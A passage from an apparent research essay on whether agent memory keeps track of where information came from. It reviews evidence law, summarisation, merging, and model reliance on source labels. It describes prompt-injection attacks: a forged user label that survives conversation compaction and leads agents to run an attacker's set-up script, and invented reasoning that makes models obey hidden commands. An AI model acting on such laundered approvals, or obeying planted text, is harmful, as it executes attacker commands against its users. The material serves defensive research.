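When the accounts agent opened the supplier's page, its software could have stored the address, the time and an exact copy. But the note the agent retrieved three weeks later was worded differently from the page. The third premise is that the record of origin survives such rewriting. A typical agent rewrites content when it saves a note, when a background process merges notes, and when compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary.

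### How courts treat copies and summaries

US federal courts have separate rules for originals, copies, summaries and repeated statements. Rule 1002 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025) requires a party to produce the original document to prove its contents, unless another rule makes an exception. For digital records, any printout that accurately reflects the stored information counts as an original.

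Rule 1003 of the Federal Rules of Evidence usually lets a party offer a duplicate instead of the original. A committee note printed with *Rule 1001. Definitions That Apply to This Article* (2018) limits duplicates to copies made by methods that virtually eliminate error. A photocopy qualifies, but a copy typed by hand does not. Even an exact duplicate may not be enough if it reproduces only part of the document, because the missing part may qualify the rest, as the note to Rule 1003 explains. For example, a search might return an account number from a notice without the warning that the notice has expired.

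The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* covers summaries of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The party offering the summary must let the other side examine or copy the underlying records. According to the rule's committee note, the summary is itself evidence and will often be the only version the jury sees. A judge can exclude it if it is argumentative or doesn't accurately reflect the records.

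*Rule 805* of the Federal Rules of Evidence deals with hearsay within hearsay, where one out-of-court statement repeats another. Each statement needs its own exception to the hearsay rule. The committee note gives the example of a hospital record that lists a patient's age because his wife told the staff. The exception for routine business records covers what the staff wrote, but the wife was not doing hospital business, so her statement has to qualify separately.

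An export of the supplier note is an original of the note. As evidence of what the web page said, it is closer to a summary, because a model chose new words. Rule 1006 would not help the company, because one page is not voluminous and the company may have no copy to show the supplier. Rule 1004 might help, because it allows other evidence of a document's contents when the originals are lost or destroyed, unless the party offering the evidence acted in bad faith. The supplier's lawyer could argue that the company is at fault for the loss because it set its software to discard every page.

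The note repeats a claim by the page's author. If the company offers the note to prove that the supplier had changed banks, that claim needs a hearsay exception. The model's rewording may not count as a statement, because Rule 801, which Indiana University reproduces, defines a statement as something a person asserts. The hearsay rule would then not cover the rewording, where a digit or a source is most likely to go wrong, and the court would have to examine it as a machine process.

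Applied to agent memory, Rule 1006 suggests keeping the original where others can check the summary against it, and Rule 805 suggests examining every retelling separately.

### How an agent can lose track of who said what

Software normally passes a conversation to a language model as a list of messages. The software sets a role field on each message to show whether the text came from the user, the model or a tool. If the supplier's web page arrives as a tool result, its role is "tool", whatever text it contains.

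Some coding agents discard these fields when they compact a conversation. They flatten the list of messages into one string, with a text label before each message to show who is speaking, and the summarising model reads this string. If a web page contains a line that begins with the user's label, nothing in the string distinguishes that line from the user's own words. Programmers usually prevent this by escaping, which means altering any label that appears inside the content so that it can't pass for a real one.

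In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested nine coding agents. Five flatten the conversation without escaping labels, and four keep roles as typed fields. Dabirsiaghi planted a forged user message claiming that the user had already approved a set-up command from the attacker's server, and tested each agent's method 15 times, five with each of three models.

| Format given to the summariser | Agent | Summaries that presented the approval as the user's |
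|---|---|---|
| Flattened text | pi | 15 of 15 |
| Flattened text | opencode | 15 of 15 |
| Flattened text | Aider | 15 of 15 |
| Flattened text | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| Flattened text | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Typed roles | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

The rates are 87–100% for flattening and 0% for typed roles. Without a forged message, none of the nine ever recorded an approval. A language model judged the summaries, and a model from a different family agreed with it on all 18 it checked. Summaries made from typed roles often still mentioned the command, but they attributed it to a document the agent had read.

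The forged label causes most of the effect. On pi, the planted words became a user instruction in 87% of cases with the label and 6% without it. But the 87–100% range is for only one forgery. With a wider set of planted texts, pi's rate was 67–69% on models from three companies.

The summarising model is following its instructions when this happens, since it is asked to record what the user wanted and the string attributes the approval to the user. Gemini CLI's summarising prompt includes a rule against following instructions found in the conversation. Dabirsiaghi applied that prompt to flattened text, with and without the rule. The rule reduced laundering from 83% to 62% on OpenAI's model, from 86% to 60% on Zhipu's and from 53% to 46% on Anthropic's. Such a rule can make a model more cautious but can't restore the role fields that flattening removed.

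Later summaries do not correct the mistake either. Dabirsiaghi compacted 18 of pi's conversations five times in a row, and the share with a laundered instruction was 67% in every round. Making the conversation longer did not keep the forged approval out of the summary, where it appeared in all three attempts at each of seven sizes, from about 2,800 to 908,000 tokens.

Dabirsiaghi used the agents' real summarising prompts and real model calls, but did not run the agents themselves. For the flattening agents, Dabirsiaghi also used their method of formatting conversations, and for the four agents with typed roles, built message lists in the same form as theirs. The conversations were synthetic, and the summariser started on command instead of when the context window filled. The comparison is therefore good evidence about how these formats behave, but it doesn't measure how often real users would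 be affected.

### From a false memory to a command

Dabirsiaghi tested whether an agent would act on a laundered approval by giving pi's summaries to a simple agent that could run commands without an approval prompt. The agent also had no sandbox to limit what a program could reach. The command was harmless and ran in an isolated container.

| Conversation size in tokens | Approval reached the summary | Agent ran the command |
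|---|---|---|
| About 2,400 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| About 26,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| About 112,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| About 263,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

At the largest size, the agent ran the command in none of the three attempts without the forged approval. Dabirsiaghi attributes the fall to the approval being less prominent, as one line among many in the summary of a long session. Session length offers little protection, since moving the forged line to the end of a long conversation brought the figure back to 4 of 5.

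The agent ran the command in 5 of 5 short sessions and 2 of 5 long ones, whether the user's approval was real or forged, so it had not detected the forgery in the longer sessions. When the agent decides what to do, it cannot tell from the summary whether an approval is real.

Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole attack on the real pi program, with a scripted user who wanted to fix some failing tests. The project's instructions pointed to a set-up guide on the attacker's server. Each session with a poisoned guide had a matching clean session, whose guide lacked only the forged line. In the poisoned sessions, the agent first inspected the set-up script and declined to run it. The user then triggered compaction and asked what was next. After that, the agent ran the script in three of six poisoned sessions and none of five clean ones. Dabirsiaghi excluded a sixth clean session, in which the agent ran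 the script before compaction.

This shows that the attack can work on a real product, but the result of "about 50% against 0%" is less certain than it sounds. If the forged line had no effect, all three executions would still fall among the six poisoned sessions about 12% of the time. Of the user messages tested, the question used here also separated the two groups most clearly. A bare "ok" produced no executions in three sessions, and a more urgent message produced some even with the clean guide. Dabirsiaghi states that the summaries of all three successful sessions contained the false approval, but also that one summary attributed nothing to the user. The test used one model, and Dabirsiaghi changed a setting so that compaction would work on a short session.

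One recorded session shows that a summary can keep the facts but reverse the conclusion. Before compaction, the agent had noted that the script used an unencrypted connection, downloaded a program and registered the computer with an outside service. The summary included all three points but added that the user had now approved the script. In about half the poisoned sessions, the summary still recorded that the agent had refused. When Dabirsiaghi wrote a thorough refusal into a staged conversation, the agent ran the command in only one of 40 attempts with forged text. It may therefore help if agents explain their objections in the conversation instead of just declining.

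### Repairing the attribution

The easiest fix is to escape the labels before flattening. Dabirsiaghi expects this to reduce laundering to the rate for text without a forged label, which was 6% on pi. Keeping typed roles avoids the problem altogether. None of the nine agents escapes labels. Dabirsiaghi reported the flaw to the developers of the five that flatten.

Another approach is to check the summary with ordinary code, since the agent's software still has the user's real messages in memory while the summariser runs. Suppose a summary records that an employee approved payments to the new account. The code compares that claim with everything the employee wrote and with the untrusted text, such as the supplier's page. If the claim is closer to the untrusted text, the code keeps it but marks it as unattributed.

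At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of laundered claims and wrongly demoted 2% of 324 legitimate ones. A stricter setting caught 82% but demoted 9%, while the most lenient caught 56% and demoted none. Requiring an exact match with the user's words demoted 72–100% of legitimate claims, because good summaries paraphrase. The legitimate claims came from only four sessions. Nobody has yet tried to evade the check, and an attacker who imitated the user's wording would probably get past it more often.

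Checking a summary depends on having the original messages, much as Rule 1006 depends on the underlying records. Once the software discards the messages, nobody can compare the summary with them.

Typed roles also protect attribution only until the summariser reads the conversation. Its summary is plain text and may omit where a claim came from. Flattening agents then make this worse by feeding the summary back to the model as a user message. Dabirsiaghi recommends giving summaries their own role and storing a source with each piece of text.

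### Source fields that disappear in a merge

Source information can also disappear without an attacker. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM uses in its own products. After each task, a language model writes one to three short lessons about what the agent should do differently. The system then merges near-duplicate lessons into guidelines, each with a support count showing how many lessons went into it.

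An earlier version of the merging code rebuilt each guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields, and dropped any field not on the list without an error message. The lost fields included the support count, which the system needed to choose guidelines, and a tag recording how the memory was made, which another team relied on. A separate bug counted some lessons twice, and an automated code reviewer found it before any person did.

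The same fault would be easy to introduce in the accounts department. One developer writes the merging code when a note has only its text, a category and a date. Months later, another developer adds a web address to every note but doesn't update the merging code. The next merge produces a note that looks sensible but lacks the address, and nobody notices until the supplier complains.

To fix this, IBM's software now enforces and tests a rule that the support counts after merging must add up to the number of lessons that went in. In one run, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines whose counts still totalled 290. If the model leaves a lesson out of every merge, the software carries it over unchanged.

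A rule for sources would need to be stricter, because the counts still add up if a merge credits the web page's lesson to the wrong guideline. The software could require every source identifier that enters a merge to be attached to at least one memory afterwards. This would have caught the missing address, but it wouldn't show that the identifier was attached to the right claim.

Merging can also lose important content. IBM's first prompt asked for a small set of highly relevant rules and produced 12. These rules raised the share of benchmark tasks that the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed by 2.9 percentage points over having no memory, while all 191 guidelines raised it by 9.5 points. Of the 191, 144 each came from a single lesson, the kind of detail that a summariser tends to treat as unimportant. Ding and colleagues also warn that consolidation can remove the exact identifier or date a later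 action needs, even when the summary still scores well on general recall tests.

### Keeping the original and a pointer to it

The natural remedy is to keep the source and link every summary to it. In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built TierMem, a system that does this. It stores an agent's full history in pages of about 1,000 tokens, which the software never changes. It also keeps short summaries, each with the identifiers of the pages it came from.

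To answer a question, TierMem first searches the summaries. A small model called a router then decides whether they contain enough information. If not, the system reads the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the full history. It can save what it finds as a new summary, with pointers to the pages that support it.

Assuming the history includes web pages the agent reads, the supplier note would go through a store with only summaries and a store with pointers as follows.

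| Event | Summaries only | Summaries with pointers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March: the agent reads the web page | The software discards the text after the session | The software keeps the text as page 118 |
| The agent saves the note | The note gives the new account number | The note gives the number and points to page 118 |
| 10 March: a background process merges the note with payment terms from an employee's message | The merged note looks like a single fact | The merged note points to page 118 and to page 96, which holds the employee's message |
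| 24 March: the invoice arrives | The agent can only reread the note | The agent or a gate can open both pages and see which one contains the number |
| The supplier complains | An investigator has only the note's wording | An investigator can compare the note with the page and spot a miscopied digit |

Zhu and colleagues tested TierMem on LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations. It answered 75.5% correctly using only its summaries, 87.3% when it always read the full history, and 85.1% when the router chose between the two. Four other memory systems that rely on summaries failed on 14.7–23.3% of questions because their summaries left out information that was in the full history. On another benchmark, LongMemEval, one of these systems failed this way on 29.6% of questions.

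In a test without the pointers, the system searched the full history instead, and overall accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.6%. On the questions that the router sent to the full history, it fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. The pointers improve accuracy modestly, but an investigator would value them mainly because they show which pages a summary came from.

The router would probably not have protected the supplier's payment. It checks whether the summary is sufficient to answer, and the note contains a complete account number, so the agent could pay without opening page 118. To prevent this, a company would have to require the agent to open the source before any payment, however complete the note looks. Even for ordinary questions, the router identified only 71.7% of those that needed the full history.

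A pointer is also only as reliable as the page it leads to. If the software stores the history as flattened text, page 118 could contain a forged line that appears to come from an employee, and the investigator would be no better able than the summariser to detect it. The original page has to keep its typed role, its address and the other details the software recorded when it arrived. Zhu and colleagues describe their links as maintaining the chain of custody, but the links do not record who had access to the stored pages.

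### The price of keeping originals

Text takes up little space. At roughly four characters per token, 10 million tokens take up about 40 megabytes, so storing everything an agent reads at that rate each working day would take about 10 gigabytes a year. Images, PDFs and complete copies of web pages need more, but most companies could afford to store those too.

Reading the originals takes more resources than storing them. On LoCoMo, TierMem with its router used about 3,980 input tokens per question, 15 times as many as with summaries alone, and took 6.76 seconds instead of 1.24. Zhu and colleagues report that it used 54.1% fewer input tokens than always reading the full history, but the saving falls to about 46% after counting the tokens the router itself reads, which their figure leaves out. The agent could limit the extra reading by opening sources only for consequential actions such as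 payments, which are probably much rarer than searches.

Privacy is a harder problem with keeping every original. A summary of a customer's email might keep only a delivery date, while the original may also mention an illness or a family dispute. Those details then stay in a store that more people may want to search after an incident. A page that the software never changes also conflicts with the right to erasure.

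Pointers can help with deletion. When a page is erased, the software can follow them in reverse to find the memories drawn from that page, then delete or rewrite those memories. But it will miss any memory whose pointer was lost in a merge.

Sometimes the company will have to erase an original but can keep the summary. It could replace page 118 with a marker recording the channel, the date and the reason for deletion. The summary would then have a known source that nobody can check. In court, Rule 1004 would apply, and the company would want to show that it deleted the page because the law required it, not because the page was embarrassing.

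### One summary, several sources

The merged note in the table, which might read "Pay the supplier within 30 days, to the new account," combines payment terms from an employee with an account number from the web. No single origin label is right for the whole note. Labelling it "employee" would make the account number look as if it came from staff, and labelling it "web page" would make the company distrust payment terms that did come from staff.

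Giving a summary the label of its least trusted source is cautious, but it soon leaves a long-running agent with almost no trusted memories. If 5% of the texts an agent reads are untrusted and each summary draws on 20 texts, only about 36% of summaries will have no untrusted source (0.95^20). Merging the summaries again shrinks that share further. People who see the same warning on most memories will soon ignore it. Labelling by majority is too lenient, because an attacker only needs to get one false sentence merged with several true ones.

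Individual statements may be a better unit to track, since courts applying Rule 805 examine each statement separately even when several arrive in one document. The memory service could save two records, one for the payment terms with a pointer to the employee's message and one for the account number with a pointer to the web page. A gate could then accept the terms and refuse the number.

Splitting works for separate facts, but not for a conclusion that needs both sources. An employee might write that the supplier's invoices now come from its parent company, while a web page gives the parent company's account number. The conclusion "Pay the supplier at this number" depends on both, so it should keep pointers to both sources and the lower of their two trust levels.

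Untrusted text can also affect a summary without appearing in it. If an untrusted page claims that a supplier's old account is closed, the model may leave the old account number out of a summary of the company's own records. Every remaining sentence has a trusted source and a correct pointer to it, but no pointer records that the page influenced what was left out.

To cover that case, the software has to record every text that was in the context window when the model wrote the summary, even if most of them had no effect. An investigator can then see which texts could have influenced the summary, and use the sources the model cites for each claim as a best guess at which ones did.

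The third premise therefore holds only if the software keeps roles typed, stores source fields outside the text that the model rewrites, tests that merges preserve those fields, and retains the originals. Even then, the software can show that the page was one of the merged note's sources, but identifying which words came from the page still requires comparing the note with the original.

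## Whether models act on source labels

Suppose the accounts department's software kept the source information through every rewrite. When the invoice arrives on 24 March, the agent retrieves two notes. One, labelled "supplier portal", gives the supplier's old account. The other, labelled "public web page", gives the new account. The model decides what the agent does next, and the fourth premise is that source labels like these change that decision.

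Experiments on this premise measure three different things:

- recognition: if someone asks, does the model pick the portal as the more reliable source?
- influence: if someone swaps the two labels, does the model choose the other account?
- direction: do the labels lead the model to the correct account more often?

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a model that always picks the most famous source is strongly influenced by labels, but in the wrong direction whenever that source is mistaken.

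### Recognition without influence

To separate recognition from influence, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 language models 500 invented scenarios with conflicting reports. In one test, two sources disagree about a fact, such as where an item is. Seven of one source's eight earlier reports had proved right, but only four of the other's. The researchers swapped the two track records and changed nothing else. They measured influence as

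P(model chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's source has the better record)

where A and B are the competing answers. In separate sessions, they asked each model which source had the better record. The table gives results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Recognised the better record (%) | Influence on the choice (percentage points) |
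|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100 | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 |

The best possible influence here is 100 points. If past accuracy is a fair guide and nothing else separates the two reports, the odds in favour of the better source are (7/8 × 1/2) to (1/8 × 1/2), or 7 to 1, so following the better record every time gives the highest expected accuracy. GPT-6 Sol did this. The three Qwen models in the table recognised the better record almost as reliably but hardly used it. Changing the order of the reports moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, compared with 0.7 for swapping the track records.

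Different prompts could change this. When the prompt restated the relevant facts before the decision, influence rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B, this time across all 500 scenarios. Arranging the same facts as a structured record made no clear further difference. Adding a rule for weighing evidence raised influence to about 65 points in both models. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed below 1 point throughout. All three models answered correctly every time a trusted record settled the question, but that record stated the answer outright, and the tests included no attempts to forge one.

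An older benchmark, *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), found a similar gap between judging sources and using those judgments. Its documents describe invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. In the simplest task, a model received a question, 15 irrelevant documents and one untrustworthy document that contained the only answer. The instructions were to ignore any source that was not clearly trustworthy and to answer "I don't know" if necessary. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy claim nearly every time, although all of them could correctly identify the better sources when asked.

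The same models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. Models that reason step by step before answering did best, apparently because they could write down a judgment of each source and then use it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates may not apply to current ones. But the difference between the two tasks still matters for the supplier, because if the search returns only the new account, the model has no alternative and must decide not to use it based on the label alone.

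### Labels that change the choice

In other experiments, source names had a large influence on models even though they added no evidence. Earlier research had mostly studied the evidence itself. Wan and colleagues (2024) examined how the relevance and style of evidence affect its influence on models, but not the effect of its source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tests that effect directly.

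The researchers built 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional entities, such as people, buildings and products, and attributed them to sources. They invented the sources so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned about a particular newspaper or agency. They then measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of each answer. Across 13 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, government agencies ranked first overall, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. All 13 also favoured a fact with any of these sources over a fact marked "No source available".

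Few of the models treated the conflict as a reason not to answer. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 gave it a probability below 10%, although nothing in the text settled the question. An accounts agent that behaved the same way would pick one of the two accounts when it should ask an employee.

Real names have similar effects. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on news coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce their preferences for particular outlets and sometimes strengthened them. Small models generally had weaker preferences than large ones.

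Some of these preferences match the source's expertise. The models chose a paper attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. Other preferences are harder to defend. Some models favoured news accounts with fewer followers, and models often treated "K years old" differently from "established in year Y", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

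The effect extends to pictures, which matters for agents that read web pages as screenshots. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) changed only the newspaper's name at the top of a news article, then asked the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the source was credible. Counting only "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" ranged from about 99.8% for the New York Times to 1% for the National Enquirer. The model ranked the eight outlets in an order close to that of professional ratings, though it rated the Daily Mail too highly. The outlet's name affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's evidence. A web domain had a similar effect to a name or logo, but a named author did not.

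*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an agent's real work. The researchers had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers in response to 4,822 requests. In a controlled test, they swapped the web addresses of two results that met the same requirements, one from a website the model favoured and one from a website it avoided. The models chose the same item more often under the favoured address in all 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points, though a few of the smallest differences could be due to chance.

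Models seem to use the address as a substitute for missing facts. When a shopping request set a price limit but a result gave no price, some models reasoned that a favoured shop usually has low prices. Adding the same acceptable price to both results reduced the preference in all five models tested, by between 2.8 and 28.3 points. Two bank account numbers look equally plausible, so an agent would have little besides the labels to help it choose between them.

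### Whether labels lead to better answers

Favouring reputable sources makes sense if they are right more often, but Song and colleagues found that a model's preference for a website could outweigh how well its products, hotels or papers met the request. They compared pairs in which one item met every requirement the other did, plus one more, and counted only cases where the model selected one of the two. The model chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a favoured website and the better one from an avoided website. The figure was 2% when it was the other way round, and 19% when the model neither favoured nor avoided either website. These are medians across models and subjects.

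More detailed source information does not necessarily help either. In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026) added different kinds of information to retrieved text in stages and measured the accuracy of the answers. They collected more than 24,000 responses from four models on six sets of questions. The last stage added provenance: a web address, the date of extraction and the number of times someone had verified the fact. The instructions named these fields but did not explain how to use them.

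Adding provenance raised accuracy by 0.049, on a scale from 0 to 1, for questions that required combining several facts. About 40% of that gain came from removing a distracting identifier at the same stage, so roughly 0.03 came from the source information. Putting the text into structured records had already lowered accuracy by 0.078. On two other sets of questions, adding provenance slightly lowered accuracy. Models told to use confidence scores did so correctly but gave worse answers.

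These results are weak evidence against source labels in agent memory. The questions tested dates, reasoning and fact-checking. The study included no hostile sources, so a label that warns about fraud could not have improved accuracy much. The study does show that a company should not assume extra fields are harmless, because a model can use a field as intended and still do worse.

### When repetition outweighs the source

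Models' preference for reliable sources can also disappear when a claim from an unreliable source is repeated. Schuster and colleagues gave models a claim from a government agency and a conflicting claim from a social media user. When they included the user's claim twice, all 13 models favoured it. The repetition changed the measured preference by 30 percentage points on average.

The number of people who agreed mattered much less than the number of times the text appeared. The change was 34 points when two users made the same statement in separate tables, but only 6 when a single table named both users. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

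Agent memory produces repetition without anyone intending it. In the MemoryDojo tests, agents acted on false memories and then saved new memories of doing so. The supplier's new account could then appear in three notes that all go back to the same web page, while the old account appears in only one. Correct labels on all four notes might not be enough unless the software also groups notes that share a source.

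### Saying that a calculator said so

A source label can influence a model even when nobody has checked the label. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied how models respond to suggested answers to problems, such as a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 (the correct answer is 127). Nine models were swayed more by a wrong answer when it was presented as a tool result than when it appeared in a user's message.

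The wording of a user's message also mattered. All nine models adopted wrong answers more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of nearly 18 percentage points. Only the wording differed, since no calculator was involved in either case.

Kawada and Kellis describe the effect with a formula, which in simplified form is:

log(odds after) = w × log(odds before) + t

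The odds compare the suggested answer with the correct one. The weight w is how much of its initial opinion the model keeps, and t is the push from the suggestion. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, w is 1. The researchers measured w at 0.30 to 0.85 for suggestions from users and 0.00 to 0.44 for suggestions from tools.

Suppose a model initially favours the correct answer by 9 to 1. A weight of 0.4 reduces those odds to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, before the suggestion's own effect is added. A tool's wrong answer therefore has lower odds to overcome. The model would keep more of its initial preference if the suggestion came from a user.

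Models often accepted errors they could spot. In logic puzzles with several conditions to satisfy at once, models judged a wrong solution invalid when asked about it separately, but adopted the same solution 93–100% of the time when someone suggested it. The tests of source reliability showed a similar gap between what models recognized and what influenced them, but here the models failed to use their judgment of the content.

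### Why anyone who writes the text can forge the label

Kawada and Kellis distinguish three kinds of provenance. Claimed provenance is the origin stated in the text itself. Role-based provenance is the text's position in the conversation, such as a user message or a tool result. Authenticated provenance is an origin established by something outside the text. A page that contains the words "verified by the supplier portal" has only claimed provenance.

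How much a label should count depends on how often it appears on content from somewhere else. For the label "supplier portal", Bayes' rule gives:

odds that the content came from the portal, after seeing the label = odds before × P(label | portal) / P(label | elsewhere)

If ordinary web pages almost never contain that label, the fraction is large and the label is good evidence. But an attacker can copy the label onto every hostile page. For those pages, P(label | elsewhere) is 1, so the fraction is at most 1 and the label doesn't help rule out an attack. The model can't solve this by reasoning better, because the genuine and forged texts can be identical.

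Authentication changes the fraction because the portal's software can attach a message authentication code, such as a keyed hash of the content, that someone without the key has almost no chance of producing. P(valid code | elsewhere) is therefore close to zero. Ordinary software checks the code and records the result in a field that the page's author cannot write to.

This establishes the origin for the software, but the model receives both the trusted field and the page's text as tokens in one context window. Research on prompt injection gives some reason to doubt that a model can reliably tell them apart.

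### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) introduced three methods that transform untrusted text before the model reads it, to help the model tell it apart from other text. Delimiting puts markers around the text, marking inserts a special character throughout it, and encoding rewrites it in a code. The study reported significantly fewer successful attacks across several tasks and models.

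Researchers still use delimiting as a standard comparison. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version that encloses every tool result in double angle brackets and adds an instruction to the system prompt not to follow any commands between them. This would have little effect on the supplier's page, which contains a false account number but no command, because the instruction does not cover whether to believe the text inside the brackets. *PARSE* (2026) makes a related criticism, that spotlighting provides no signal when hostile text looks like ordinary document content.

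Marking may also work for a different reason than its designers intended. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests suggesting that inserting a sign throughout an email helps mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's instructions, which makes the model less likely to read them as commands. This is closer to garbling the attack than to telling the model where the text came from. The inserted signs also roughly double the number of tokens in the marked text.

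A model that resists a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites 2025 studies by Nasr and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues, in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. These figures are for defended models in general, so they do not show how much protection marking provides by itself.

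Ye and colleagues' explanation is that a text's style can override its role tag. They trained a simple classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The training examples were identical web texts inside different role tags, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then tagged an entire conversation about gardening as coming from the user. For the passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifier still gave an average probability of 85% to reasoning and only 2% to the user.

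An attacker can make a model more likely to follow a planted command by adding text that sounds like the model's own reasoning. In one test, an agent was asked to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload secret files. With the command alone, five of six OpenAI models followed it in 0–2% of attempts and the sixth in 26%. When the page also contained invented reasoning that justified the command, all six followed it in 56–70% of attempts. In a related test with harmful requests, rephrasing the invented reasoning in a different style without changing its argument cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%.

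Typed roles did stop the forged approval in the compaction tests, but that forgery imitated a text label. Ye and colleagues imitated a writing style, which no change of format can remove. Typed roles are therefore worth keeping, but they do not guarantee that a model will treat text from a web page as coming from a web page.

### Training models to use sources

Models' preferences for sources come at least partly from training. Khan and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a model that started from the same base but was further trained differently, and the two had markedly different preferences. Exposure to an outlet in training text does not seem to explain these preferences alone. In ten collections of training text, how often a news outlet appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" did not match how highly the models ranked it.

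Song and colleagues showed how training can create a preference for a source. They trained three small models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses, one marked as better. Each model was trained on 5,000 pairs of products from two invented shops, and the better response always chose the product that best fitted the request. After training in which one shop supplied that product in 80% of pairs, the models picked that shop 70–75% of the time when choosing between equally good products. When the shop had supplied the better product in 20% of pairs, they picked it 25–29% of the time.

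The method can also remove a preference. Before training, the same models chose Amazon over three competitors in 54–63% of cases where the products were equally suitable. They chose Amazon in 50–52% of such cases after training in which Amazon and its competitor supplied the better product equally often.

A model that had learned from thousands of examples that the supplier's website is reliable would still favour that website the day after a break-in. This is a weakness of relying on learned preferences for agent memory. Training teaches the model to associate a name with good content in general, whereas an origin record describes a specific page at a specific time.

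Training can also make a model less sensitive to repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts with repeated text as it had originally answered them without the repetition. They also instructed it to consider the sources. When a government source conflicted with an unattributed statement, the effect of repeating text fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to kinds of source the model had not been trained on.

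A different approach, which Schuster and colleagues attribute to Pan and colleagues (2024), trains models to use credibility information as they write an answer. None of this work shows that training can teach a model to tell a genuine label from a forged one. In tests, the trained models chose answers or products but did not make payments or take other actions with lasting effects.

### Why the results differ

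Two of these studies tested Qwen3.5-27B and got very different results. Swapping the sources' track records changed its choices by 0.7 percentage points, while swapping web addresses changed them by 43.7 points for shopping, 15.0 for scholarly papers and 8.6 for hotels. The tasks differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. A likely explanation for the difference is that a familiar address brings up associations from training, while a track record affects the choice only if the model applies it to the decision.

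A label such as "public web page" falls somewhere between the two, because it names a familiar kind of source without naming a brand. The invented agencies and newspapers in the tests by Schuster and colleagues were similar, and they influenced all the models. So the labels on the two supplier notes would probably have some effect on most models, though the size is hard to predict from either study.

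The wording of instructions explains some of the other differences. Telling models not to be biased hardly changed their choice of news. Song and colleagues found that telling models a shop's address had nothing to do with its prices also had almost no effect, but telling them the less favoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. The rule for weighing evidence also had a large effect on the two 27-billion-parameter models that received it. It seems easier to get a model to use a source in a particular way than to get it to disregard one. For the accounts agent, "bank details from public web pages need confirmation from the portal" would be a better instruction than "be careful with unreliable sources".

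Even a well-worded rule works only if the model applies it, and results for one model are a poor guide to another. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol differed by almost 94 points in their response to track records. The newest of the three Qwen models in the table had the smallest response, so a newer version is not necessarily better. A company would have to retest its agent whenever it changed the model.

Source labels often change what models choose, so the fourth premise is true, but this is not very reassuring. Models can follow a familiar name instead of the evidence, repetition can cancel a label's effect, and an attacker who can write the label can also use it to influence the model's choice.

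### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies fully tests the case that matters for the supplier. Song and colleagues swapped labels on the same content, but included no verified label and no purchases. Kawada and Kellis compared claimed and role-based provenance, but measured answers to problems. Ye and colleagues measured harmful actions, but varied the style of the attack rather than the reliability of a source.

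A better experiment would give an agent the same note about the new account under four conditions:

| Label | How the agent receives it |
|---|---|
| True | The software records "public web page" in a separate field |
| False | The page's text contains the words "supplier portal" |
| Absent | There is no source information |
| Verified | The software records "supplier portal" in the separate field after checking an authentication code |

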